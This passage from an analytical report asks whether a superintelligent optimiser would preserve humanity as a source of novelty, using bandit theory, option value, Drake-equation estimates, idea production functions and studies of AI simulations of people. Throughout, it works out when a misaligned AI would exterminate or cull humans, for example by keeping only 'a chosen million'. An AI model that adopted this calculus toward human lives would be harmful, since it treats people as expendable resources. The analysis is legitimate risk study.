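For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, the index falls with p as follows.

| Chance that the lever pays | Gittins index |
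|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 |

Suppose a lever has a 10% chance of working, and a working lever gives a reward of 1 on every pull. A single pull is worth only 0.1 on average, but the agent should try the lever even if it could have a certain 0.9 instead, because it can keep pulling a working lever for ever and loses only one turn if the lever fails. If the chance of working is only 1%, a certain reward of 0.6 is better, and the agent should leave the lever alone without ever finding out whether it works.

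If each aspect of human life is a lever, a paperclip maximiser would start with the most promising. As it went on, it would be less and less likely to learn anything from the remaining levers, while the methods it already had would keep improving. Eventually the index of every remaining lever would be below the return it could already count on. An optimal agent can stop looking at that point even if, as the complexity post argues, human civilisation might still contain some useful pattern.

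A patient optimiser reaches this point much later. With a discount factor of 0.999999, even a lever with a 0.1% chance of paying has an index of about 0.999. A machine that plans for billions of years would therefore explore for much longer than people might expect. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend its first million years, and all the resources of one of its billion galaxies, trying every plausible recipe without repeating any. When further improvements became negligible, it would switch all at once to making the best cheesecake it had found, and continue until the end of time.

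Gittins's solution requires that a lever stay the same while nobody pulls it, but people would go on inventing things even when the maximiser wasn't watching, so a subject with a low index could become worth checking again. This is the best reason to think that exploration might continue, and it depends on humans being close to an open-ended system. Their past record could also count in their favour. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue in *Position* that past compression progress can, at least in theory, indicate where more is to come. An optimiser might then keep checking on people as long as the checks were useful. But a paperclip maximiser would need the new ideas to be relevant to paperclips, and a long run of checks that found nothing would lower the value it expected from the next one.

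### Why an irreversible loss is a reason to wait

Destroying a source of information removes the chance to learn from it later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how this affects irreversible decisions, such as building on a wilderness. A planner who weighs only today's expected costs and benefits will choose the irreversible course too often, because the calculation leaves out the advantage of deciding later with better information, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

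Suppose the Earth's material is worth 20 to a paperclip maximiser if it destroys humanity now, and 18 if it waits a century. There is a 5% chance that humans will turn out to be worth 200 to it and a 95% chance that they will be worth nothing, and the century is long enough to find out. If it had to decide once and for all today, keeping humans would be worth 5% of 200, which is 10, and it would destroy them for the 20. If it is free to wait, it can keep them in the good case and destroy them in the bad one:

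0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 18 = 27.1

Waiting is therefore the best choice, and remains so as long as the chance that humans are worth 200 is above about 1.1%. This makes precise the claim in the generative ethic that extinction permanently closes off possibilities. It also answers part of the argument from bandit problems, because an agent can usually return to a lever it has stopped pulling but can't bring humans back after killing everybody.

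But in 95 cases out of 100, humanity is destroyed at the end of the century. Option value comes from the chance of learning something that would change the decision, so it disappears once the optimiser no longer expects to learn such a thing. It also justifies keeping only what is needed to hold the option open, which might be less than a living population. Waiting can have irreversible effects too, for example if humans use the century to build a rival machine.

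### The decision rule

The algebra at the start assumed that a substitute gives the optimiser the same benefit as humans. Most substitutes would give more or less, so the rule needs a separate benefit for each. Let V_h be the value of what the optimiser expects to learn from humans, including option value, and K what it loses by keeping them. Let V_s and S be the corresponding figures for the best substitute. The optimiser keeps humans only if

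V_h − K > V_s − S and V_h − K > 0

Being the best source of novelty is not enough to make humans worth keeping, because a substitute that provides less novelty may also use fewer resources. Suppose humans are worth 100 to an optimiser and keeping them uses resources worth 30, for a net value of 70. A substitute worth 50 that uses resources worth 5 has a net value of 45, so the optimiser keeps humans. If an improved substitute is worth 80 and uses the same resources, its net value is 75, and the optimiser switches to it even though it would learn more from humans.

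This rule applies when the optimiser has to choose between humans and the substitute. If it can have both, it compares K with what humans add to the substitute. Suppose the two are worth 110 together, because much of what the optimiser learns from them is the same. Humans then add only 30, which just equals K, and if the substitute improved in a way that made them more redundant, they would no longer be worth keeping. If K were only 1, as in Musk's version of the argument, they would be well worth keeping.

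An optimiser would also have to keep applying the rule, because every term in it can change as the optimiser learns more and builds better substitutes for humans. Even if it decided to keep humans this century, it could change that decision in the next.

### Whether any capable agent would be curious

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that every capable AI would come to value discovery for its own sake, though humans' prospects would be somewhat better if that happened. They accept that any capable agent must investigate things it does not understand, but they don't think it needs to enjoy doing so. In people, the impulse to investigate is tied to desire and pleasure because of how the brain evolved, and it is a rather poor guide to useful knowledge. The mathematics of lightning often bores students, even though it has far more practical value than the stories about Thor. An agent could instead decide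 what to investigate by estimating the value of information, just as the chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without looking forward to the thrill of winning.

An AI that lacked curiosity would not want to acquire it either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a machine that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It might correctly predict that it would enjoy having human feelings and never wish to change back. It would still refuse them, because it would also predict that it would spend resources on enjoyment and make fewer cubes. They apply the same argument to boredom. Yudkowsky had already argued in *Value is Fragile* that the human need for regular novelty is one particular mechanism that evolution happened to produce, and that a mind with every human value except boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever.

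They also suggest that even an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. This is harder to reconcile with the example of the cubes, because a machine that valued discovery for its own sake would have as much reason to protect that value as the other machine has to protect its interest in titanium. They allow for such exceptions, and for the possibility that language models, like humans, will come to value for their own sake some things that were at first only useful. Their argument is strong against the idea that intelligence *requires* a love of novelty, but it leaves open whether training might produce one by accident. The complexity post proposes looking for signs of a preference for complexity in present and future AI models. That would be a reasonable test, although a preference found in today's models might not survive in far more capable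 ones.

Schmidhuber has spent decades trying to build curious machines, and he expects them to exist. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* he calls curiosity essential for agents that learn from their own experiments. But he doesn't expect their interest in people to last. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that AIs would be extremely interested in humans for as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that they would be fascinated at first by life and by their own origins, would lose interest once they understood them, and would then find other AIs the most interesting source of information. His theory of compression progress implies that interest in any source with a limited number of patterns will fade in this way.

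In the BCG interview, he gives a second reason, unrelated to learning. He says most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, with whom they can compete or cooperate, as frogs are in other frogs. There are exceptions, since some people spend their careers studying frogs. But if similarity were the main influence on an AI's interests, the AI might care little about humans even before it understood them.

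Schmidhuber told Fridman that AIs' loss of interest in humans would give people a sort of protection, and that AIs would leave for space because the rest of the solar system gets two billion times more solar energy than the Earth. In this argument humans survive because the AIs want nothing from them, which is partly the opposite of the argument about novelty. Schmidhuber's argument would fail if the AIs wanted the Earth's material as well as everything else. He expects them to keep expanding and to need matter and energy to do it, and he acknowledged in the Hindu interview that humans have accidentally exterminated many species.

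His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore mostly about why an AI would start studying humans. He expects AIs to have a real fascination with life, while they expect AIs to calculate what is worth knowing. On both accounts, the AIs would probably stop studying humans eventually.

Both accounts also assume that an AI can work out what serves its goals. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the usual theory of convergent goals requires an impossible calculation. An agent with a single overriding objective would have to consider every sequence of events that might affect it, and there are too many to consider. In chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences. A paperclip maximiser that set out to remove every obstacle would have to list obstacles including hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds,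 then work out how its plans for dealing with them affected each other. Living things avoid this problem because evolution gave them many separate preferences that direct their attention to what matters. Heylighen believes that language models avoid it by absorbing human values from text, which also makes them unlikely to pursue one goal regardless of the consequences.

He hardly discusses curiosity, except to list it among the things that brain chemistry regulates in animals. But his argument would count against the complexity post as much as against the fear of AI. Greater intelligence is one of the convergent goals he rejects, and the post relies on it to argue that every superintelligence will want new patterns. If an agent can't derive useful means from a single fixed objective, it can't derive a reason to destroy humans or to preserve them. The formula for the value of information would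 also describe such an agent poorly, because the formula assumes that all results can be compared on one scale.

But the argument from the number of sequences seems too strong. Stockfish can't examine 10^88 sequences either, yet it plays chess better than any human while pursuing only the goal of winning. An agent can see that removing a few obstacles would help without listing them all, and that some part of human civilisation is worth examining without having a complete theory of it. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts tend to work only in the field they were made for. That may limit today's systems, but it doesn't show that a general set of shortcuts is impossible, and he accepts that humans have one.

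Heylighen also makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves. He warns against giving agents this power, because natural selection among the copies could give them values of their own and make them compete with people for electricity. Selection probably favoured curiosity in animals because knowledge often proves useful in ways nobody could foresee, and it might favour curiosity in self-copying machines too. If so, the machines most likely to develop a lasting taste for novelty without anybody designing it would also be competing with humans for resources.

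## How scarce humans are as a source of novelty

Writers who call humans a scarce source of novelty may mean that civilisations are rare in the universe, that humans are the only creatures on Earth that produce ideas in quantity, or that no two people are alike. All three claims could be true, but they support different conclusions. If civilisations are rare, an optimiser has a reason to keep one, though a small population might be enough. If the supply of ideas depends on how many people work on them, the optimiser has a reason to keep a large population. Only the claim that no two people are alike could give it a reason to keep everybody.

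### Civilisations in the universe

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* compares humanity to Potosí, the Bolivian mountain that once supplied much of the world's silver. But astronomers have looked at very little of the universe closely enough to notice another civilisation. The usual tool for estimating how many exist is the Drake equation:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

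R* is the number of stars that form in our galaxy each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the average number of habitable planets per star with planets. Life starts on a fraction f_l of the habitable planets, intelligent life appears on a fraction f_i of the planets with life, and a fraction f_c of the resulting civilisations send out detectable signals for L years. Multiplying these gives N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy at any one time.

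People used to put a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how misleading this can be. In its toy example, the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, the best guess, that chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations and would almost certainly not be empty. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21%, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

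They then did the same with the real equation, using ranges that reflected scientific disagreement. For example, the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence ran from 0.001 to 1, and the lifetime of a detectable civilisation from 100 years to 10 billion. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy was about 27 million, but the median was only about 0.3. They estimated a 52% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for the failure to find any aliens raised these figures to 53–99.6% and 39–85% respectively, depending on how likely existing searches were to have found them.

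These results depend heavily on f_l, the chance that life starts. f_l can't be greater than 1, but it can be as close to zero as the modeller allows, so more uncertainty about the origin of life mostly raises the estimated chance that we are alone. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, reproduced the model and found that the assumptions about f_l accounted for most of the very low values, some below 10^−100.

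Baak and Snoek also object that the original analysis ignores the one civilisation we know about. If a model predicts n civilisations in the observable universe on average, the chance that it has at least one is

1 − e^(−n)

This is below 5% when n is below about 0.051, so they discard every combination of factors that predicts fewer than that.

| | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
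|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues | 52% | 38% |
| Baak and Snoek's reproduction | 48% | 26% |
| After counting humanity as evidence | 32% | 2.4% |

"Alone" here means the model predicts fewer than one civilisation on average. If the predicted average is exactly one, there is still a 42% chance that others exist, given that we do.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that our own existence is no evidence of how easily life starts, because anyone who asks must already live on a planet where it did. Baak and Snoek rely on the reply, which *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) also defends, that we should ask how probable the evidence was before it occurred. Similarly, someone who sees a coin land heads many times in a row should suspect that it has two heads, even though the tosses have already happened. The comparison is imperfect because the person tossing the coin could have seen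 tails, whereas nobody could have observed a universe without observers. The fall to 2.4% is therefore only as convincing as this reply to Carter.

Geology and biology give some information about the individual factors. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) calculates odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly in Earth-like conditions, based on an estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how strongly life's early start supports this conclusion. Earth-like conditions may also be rare.

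Intelligence may be the harder part. Carter noticed that humans appeared fairly late in the time available, and inferred that evolution had to pass through one or two "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the Sun will last. Human-like life would then be exceedingly rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation for the timing. The Earth's surface may at first have been unfit for complex cells, animals and people, and each may have evolved once conditions allowed it. The paper doesn't claim to disprove Carter's model, but if its explanation is right, f_i could be much higher than he thought.

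Our failure to detect other civilisations doesn't settle whether they exist either. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) model planets that gain and lose life, intelligence and space technology at random, and calculate the chance that a signal would have reached us during the roughly 65 years in which we could have noticed it. The median chance was below 42% across a wide range of assumptions, and below 6% if habitable planets typically take as long as the Earth did, about 4.5 billion years, to produce a civilisation with space technology. On those assumptions, we should expect to have detected no signal even if other civilisations exist.

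For an optimiser, having very distant neighbours may be little different from being alone. The observable universe has about 67 billion times as many stars as our galaxy. If it contained 1,000 civilisations, there would be one per 67 million galaxies like ours, and an optimiser that destroyed humanity would have to travel extremely far to study another. The case for rarity is therefore reasonably strong within the region an optimiser could explore soon. However, the Drake equation covers only civilisations, and an optimiser might also learn a lot from a planet full of animals.

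However, the rarity that makes humans hard to replace also weakens the best reason the complexity post gives for wanting their novelty. In the post, the paperclip maximiser would study humans in case it met a screwdriver maximiser from elsewhere. Another civilisation would have to build that rival, so if civilisations are rare, the paperclip maximiser is unlikely to meet one and has less use for what humans could teach it about fighting rivals. An optimiser could still want human novelty for other purposes, or to compete with another AI built on Earth.

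### Researchers and the supply of ideas

On Earth, humans have had little competition as producers of ideas. Economists describe this supply with an idea production function, which relates the number of new ideas to the people who look for them. A standard version comes from the economist Charles Jones (1995). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write it as

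new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and A is the existing stock of ideas. If λ is below 1, extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, the stock of ideas grows more slowly in percentage terms as it gets larger, unless research effort increases. For growth to stay steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that

growth rate of ideas = λ × growth rate of researchers / β

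Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2. The number of researchers must then grow by 4% a year to keep the stock of ideas growing by 2% a year. After a century, this takes about 50 times as many researchers. If their number stays constant, growth in the stock of ideas falls from 2% to 0.4% a year by the end of the century, and the stock slightly more than doubles rather than growing sevenfold.

The evidence suggests that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips every two years required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues write that steady progress has needed ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

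This counts both for and against preserving humans. It gives an optimiser a reason to keep many researchers, because the number of people affects how quickly ideas arrive. But on this model, a constant population would go on having new ideas indefinitely while adding less and less relative to what the optimiser already had. To get the same percentage improvement each year, the optimiser would have to keep increasing the number of humans.

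AI changes the equation because it adds another source of research effort. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, A stands for the efficiency of AI algorithms. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. The authors ask when this loop would make progress accelerate with the number of human researchers, the amount of computing power and other outside inputs held constant. They use elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if

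ε(new ideas, A) + ε(new ideas, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

where C is AI capability. The first term is the effect of existing ideas on finding new ones, as in Jones's model, and the product is the loop that runs through AI. Without AI, only the first term remains, and past evidence puts it well below 1.

The paper then makes a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI capability. It finds that acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. In a survey, engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and the paper describes the engineers' estimate as very likely too high. On these figures, the loop has at most about 60% of the strength it needs, although the paper predicts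 that it will get stronger. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The 15% threshold concerns whether research progress accelerates, not whether it needs humans. AI systems might still do research without people below the threshold, but at a slowing rate, as human researchers do when their number is constant. Progress might also accelerate above it and still depend on people, because the model holds the number of human researchers constant rather than removing them. Premise 3 (few other things produce novelty) is closer to what Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatability, where AI can work without human researchers and make improvements at least as good as theirs at the same cost.

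What the optimiser would lose without humans depends on how human and AI research combine. Suppose there are 100 human researchers and enough AI systems to do the work of 100 more, and that AI capacity then grows until it can do the work of 10,000.

| How the two combine | Research effort before | Research effort after | Effort after, without humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes: L + K | 200 | 10,100 | 10,000 |
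| Complements: √(L × K) | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |

If AI can replace people in every part of research, the optimiser loses only 1% of its research effort by removing all the humans after AI has expanded. If humans and AI are each useless for research without the other, it loses all of its research effort, and the growth of AI makes an extra human researcher ten times as useful as before.

People could be complements of this kind if AI lacked some ability that research requires, such as the taste to choose a promising question. Cunningham and colleagues list this as a possible bottleneck. They also suggest that AI might improve quickly at work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, but slowly elsewhere. Humans might then be a scarce source of only certain kinds of ideas. But Cunningham and colleagues say that nobody understands the differences between humans and AI systems well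 enough to know what the true function looks like. AI may also later acquire an ability it lacks today, so it could make people more valuable shortly before it makes them redundant.

### Unique people and marginal value

Even if every person is unique, as the generative ethic holds, an optimiser might lose very little if only one person died. Economists call this loss the person's marginal value, as opposed to the total value of the population.

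Suppose an optimiser needs one discovery, any of several sources might provide it, and each has an independent 10% chance of success. A second success adds nothing. The k-th source then matters only if all the others fail, so its marginal value is

0.1 × 0.9^(k−1)

as a fraction of the prize.

| Number of sources | Chance of at least one success | Marginal value of the last source |
|---|---|---|
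| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.04 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 0.000003 |

This calculation does not require the sources to be alike. All 50 could be people with different bodies, histories and ways of thinking, and the fiftieth would still be worth about 0.0006 of the prize. Very different people can make the same discovery, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus.

The result depends on the sources competing for a single prize. If every source could make a separate discovery that the optimiser wanted, the fiftieth would be worth 0.1 of a prize, just like the first. If the optimiser wanted poems, they might fit this case better than technical inventions, since one good poem doesn't make another redundant.

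One extra person adds little whatever the chance of success, because somebody else will probably succeed if the chance is high, and the extra person will probably fail if it is low. For n equally promising sources, the last is worth most when each has a 1 in n chance, and even then it is worth only about 1/(2.7n) of the prize. For one person among eight billion, that is about one part in 22 billion. On the same assumptions, losing a million people would lower the expected value by about 0.005% of the prize, and losing all of humanity would lower it by 63% of the prize.

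### The dispute over drugs from wild species

Economists had a similar argument in the 1990s about whether drug companies would pay to protect wild species. Many medicines come from plants and other organisms, and conservationists hoped that the chance of finding more would make rainforests too valuable to clear.

Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, found that it probably would not. They treated species as equally promising sources, as in the calculation above, so that a useful compound from one could make the others unnecessary. With about 250,000 plant species to test, the marginal species was worth less than $10,000 even at the most favourable chance of success. In western Ecuador, the most valuable region they examined, this came to only about $21 per hectare.

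Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, replied that researchers use their knowledge of ecology and related species to decide where to look first, so a promising source saves them the expense of testing many poor ones. Rausser and Small estimated that, with this saving included, land in western Ecuador could be worth about $9,200 a hectare, more than 400 times the earlier figure.

Christopher Costello and Michael Ward re-examined both estimates in 2006 and traced most of this gap to the numbers each team had assumed, rather than to the difference in method. They concluded that the search for drugs was unlikely to pay for much conservation. But Rausser and Small's general point, that sources with unequal promise have unequal marginal values, still holds. Suppose one of 50 sources has a 50% chance of success and the other 49 have a 2% chance each. Losing the best source lowers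 the chance of finding the prize by about 19 percentage points, while losing one of the others lowers it by about 0.4.

An optimiser can judge that human civilisation is a more promising source of novelty than the rest of the solar system without examining every asteroid, which gives it a reason to preserve humanity. But the same reasoning applies within humanity. If the optimiser can tell which people are likely to produce something useful, it has a stronger reason to keep them and a weaker reason to keep everyone else. On this argument, ordinary people are safer if the optimiser can't predict who will surprise it.

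### Weitzman's rule

Conservationists also have to decide which species to protect when they can't afford to protect them all. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a rule for this in *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998). Noah has limited space and should give priority to the species with the highest score:

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is the species' distinctiveness, U is the direct value of having it, ΔP is the increase in its chance of survival if Noah takes it aboard, and C is the cost of doing so. Weitzman pictured each species as a library. Its distinctiveness depends on how many of its books no other surviving library has, so a small library of rare books can matter more than a large one of common books.

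The rule can apply to people as well as species, but D then depends on who else survives. Suppose humanity contains 1,000 units of information that an optimiser can't get elsewhere, and a well-chosen million people contain 950 of them. Keeping people alive uses resources in proportion to their number, and for all eight billion those resources are worth 80 of the same units. For simplicity, let U be 0, and let ΔP be 1, so that people survive only if the optimiser protects them.

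| Who the optimiser adds | Who is already safe | D | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of humanity | Nobody | 1,000 | 80 | 12.5 |
| A chosen million people | Nobody | 950 | 0.01 | 95,000 |
| Everybody else | The chosen million | 50 | 80 | 0.6 |
| One last person | Everybody else | 10^−10 | 10^−8 | 0.01 |

A score above 1 means that the optimiser gains more than it gives up. Humanity as a whole scores well above 1, so the optimiser would keep everybody if the only alternative were to keep nobody. But it would do better by keeping only the chosen million, for a net gain of nearly 950 instead of 920. The last person does not score above 1, even though no one else is exactly like them. All these scores would fall if good copies or records of people survived, because the libraries would then have duplicates.

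The numbers are invented, and assuming that a million people contain most of what the optimiser wants favours a small population. That assumption may be plausible for existing languages, genes and skills, but it is less plausible for discoveries nobody has made yet. If each person has a 1 in 8 billion chance of making some crucial discovery in their lifetime, a million people have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of making it. An optimiser in a hurry would then have good reason to keep far more people.

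A patient optimiser could instead keep a small population and wait. A steady population of a million would take 8,000 generations, or about 200,000 years, to produce as many people as are alive today. That is a short delay for a machine that plans for billions of years, though such a small society might not be able to sustain advanced research.

ΔP also depends on the period over which survival is measured. Protecting a population could raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years from nearly zero to nearly one, but protecting a particular adult would hardly change that person's chance of surviving that long unless the optimiser also found a way to stop ageing. An optimiser that applied Weitzman's rule over such a period would therefore have a reason to protect a population, but almost none to protect any particular member.

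## Whether humans can be copied, simulated or recorded

An optimiser would have even less reason to protect a particular person if it could copy that person or get similar behaviour from a machine. Copying can mean several things, some much harder than others.

### Three kinds of copying

If an optimiser copied a novelist who was halfway through a book, the copy would have her memories and habits and would finish the book much as she would have. If it produced another person of the same kind, that second novelist would write a different book. If it reproduced only the statistical pattern of human behaviour, the resulting system would write books with the same mix of plots, styles and mistakes as novelists' books in general, without matching any particular novelist's.

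Nobody has ever copied a particular person, though producing more people is routine. An optimiser with frozen embryos, a library and some way to raise children could in principle restart a human population. Language models already reproduce part of the statistical pattern of human writing.

Which of these would be enough depends on why the optimiser wants humans. In another version of the argument, the online essay *AI Needs Us?* assumes that a superintelligence will want to learn as much as possible, and concludes that it must keep humans because no model of them can be complete.

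| Version | What the optimiser wants | What could replace living humans |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity post | Patterns that help with its objective | The statistical pattern, or other people if it wants patterns that don't exist yet |
| Musk | To see how humanity develops | Other people, unless it cares about this particular history |
| Generative ethic | Outcomes from people who are each unique | At least a copy of every person, and perhaps nothing |
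| *AI Needs Us?* | The fullest possible knowledge of humanity | Perhaps nothing, since any copy would diverge from the original |

### The case against copying

*AI Needs Us?* starts from the saying that the map is not the territory. A city map leaves things out, and a map that left out nothing would be a second city. The essay argues that an AI's model of humanity would have the same limitation because of incompressibility, irreducibility and chaos.

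A complete description of a human life, down to every thought, may be incompressible. In the terms used earlier, its Kolmogorov complexity would be close to its full length, so an AI that wanted the whole description would have to store all of it. But incompressible data can still be easy to copy. A laptop can duplicate a file of a billion coin flips in seconds. A true barrier to copying would have to resemble the rule in quantum physics that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) allows that human identity could turn out to be uncopiable in this way, but he doesn't claim that it is.

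Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. Astronomers can work out where a planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on every day in between, so its orbit is reducible. Some cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, seem to have no such shortcut. The essay suggests that human society has no shortcut either.

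If humans are computationally irreducible, no formula will predict human history. But any machine that has the rules and the starting state can run an irreducible process step by step, and if it takes a millionth of the usual time for each step, it will finish long before the original. Irreducibility also undermines the complexity post's claim that a machine can't learn anything new from simulations. Nobody can know how a simulation of irreducible humans will turn out without running it, so the result could be new even to the machine that built it.

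Chaos is a more serious obstacle, because it prevents the simulation from starting in the right state. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. In the essay's example, a game of billiards, the first few collisions are easy to predict, but predicting the ninth requires including the gravitational pull of a person standing next to the table. According to a calculation that the essay attributes to Berry, the 56th collision depends on every elementary particle in the universe.

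Suppose that errors double every d days, that the first measurement is off by e, and that a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches L. The forecast then lasts for

T = d × log₂(L / e)

If errors double every two days and the initial error is a thousandth of L, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate extend it to 40 days, and instruments a million times as accurate extend it to 60. A superintelligence could therefore have far better data about people than anybody has today and still be unable to predict what they will be doing in ten years.

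### Sampling what nobody can predict

This is a good argument that an AI could not predict human history in detail, but a much weaker one that it needs humans, because an unpredictable process can still be sampled. Weather models cannot forecast the weather on a given day 50 years from now, but they can generate thousands of realistic days for that season, with storms and dry spells in the right proportions. An engineer deciding how high to build a dam can use this generated weather, since the dam has to withstand the range of possible floods rather than one flood on a known date.

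Because history is chaotic, a simulation of humanity that started from an approximate picture of today's world would soon diverge from real history, and it couldn't be used to predict who will win an election in 2100. But a good enough simulation would still generate elections, inventions and fashions as surprising as the real ones. Chaos therefore makes it harder to replace this particular history than to replace humans as a source of surprises.

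An optimiser might still need this particular history rather than a plausible alternative, because what people actually do next affects it while they share a planet. But that need would end if the people were gone, so it can't be a reason to keep them. The remaining possibility is an optimiser that cares about this history for its own sake, as Musk's curious AI might.

A commenter on the essay objected that its argument proves too much. The only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so an AI that wanted maximal knowledge would have just as much reason to turn people's atoms into computers that calculate pi. The author replied that a superintelligence must value learning about increasingly complex things, and would prefer humanity to pi. That may be true of some AIs, but it adds a premise about what the AI wants, and the argument from information theory does not support the conclusion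 without it.

The author's better answer to the suggestion that a coarse model would do is that complex systems often depend on rare events. A coarse model might capture the world economy on an ordinary day but miss a small invention that transforms it. Whether a model can produce such events depends on its type, as weather shows. A program that only reshuffles the past century's daily temperatures can never produce a record heatwave, but one that calculates the movement of air and heat can, because it includes the causes of heatwaves. To replace humans as a source of surprises, an optimiser might similarly need a model that includes whatever leads people to do things nobody has done before.

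### How long calibration takes

A simulation also needs real people to check it against. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* accepted that an AI would need some humans to calibrate its simulations, which it might want for predicting civilisations and AIs elsewhere in space, but argued that it would no longer need them once calibration had succeeded. The author doubted that it could succeed. The commenter also suggested that the AI might use "physical simulations", meaning thousands of real planets where people live under a partly artificial sky. In this report's terms, that would be producing more people of the same kind.

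Calibration takes longest for rare behaviour. An observer who sees no instance of an event in n person-years can be about 95% confident that it happens less than 3/n times per person-year. Ruling out a rate above one per billion person-years with that confidence therefore takes three billion person-years of observation. Eight billion people supply that in four and a half months, whereas a population of a million would take 3,000 years.

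In both cases the task eventually ends. People arguably keep changing, so a model calibrated today will be wrong about the people of the next century, but this matters only if those people exist and the optimiser needs to predict them.

### How well current systems simulate people

A person's writing is the most available material for imitating them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, consider a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the author's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary did not mention, it would probably make one up. A diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it, and many different brains could have produced the same diary.

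Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts people's choices remarkably well, but questions whether this is evidence that it works like the human mind. This objection would matter little for an optimiser that needed only the statistical pattern of human choices, as long as the predictions held up in new situations.

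Predicting a particular individual is harder. In 2024 Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to language models, which then answered survey questions in their place. These agents reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Relative accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the agent matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. If people repeat 80% of their answers and an agent matches 68%, its relative accuracy is 85%.

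Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the data from that study are not public and that the interviews may have overlapped with the test questions. They ran a larger test, with 19 new studies, 164 outcomes and 1,784 participants. Each participant had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, and a language model given those answers acted as the person's "digital twin". An accuracy of 1 means the twin and the human gave identical answers. The correlation shows whether people who scored higher than others had twins that also scored higher.

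| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because random answers score 0.629. Giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers, rather than only basic facts such as age, sex and religion, raised accuracy by just 0.002, which was not statistically significant. It did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still weak. The twins also varied less than the people they represented, and tended towards stereotypes.

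The twins did little better at estimating the average opinion of the whole group. Their averages were typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human ones. Peng and colleagues note that one would expect roughly the same error from asking ten people. An optimiser that had only these twins would therefore gain a good deal from keeping even a few dozen humans.

Giving a model more text about a person may not make its simulation of them more accurate. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's social-media posts and asked the models to complete a personality questionnaire as those people. Longer samples did not reliably reduce the error, and the models often gave middling answers for people with extreme personalities. However, the test used older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

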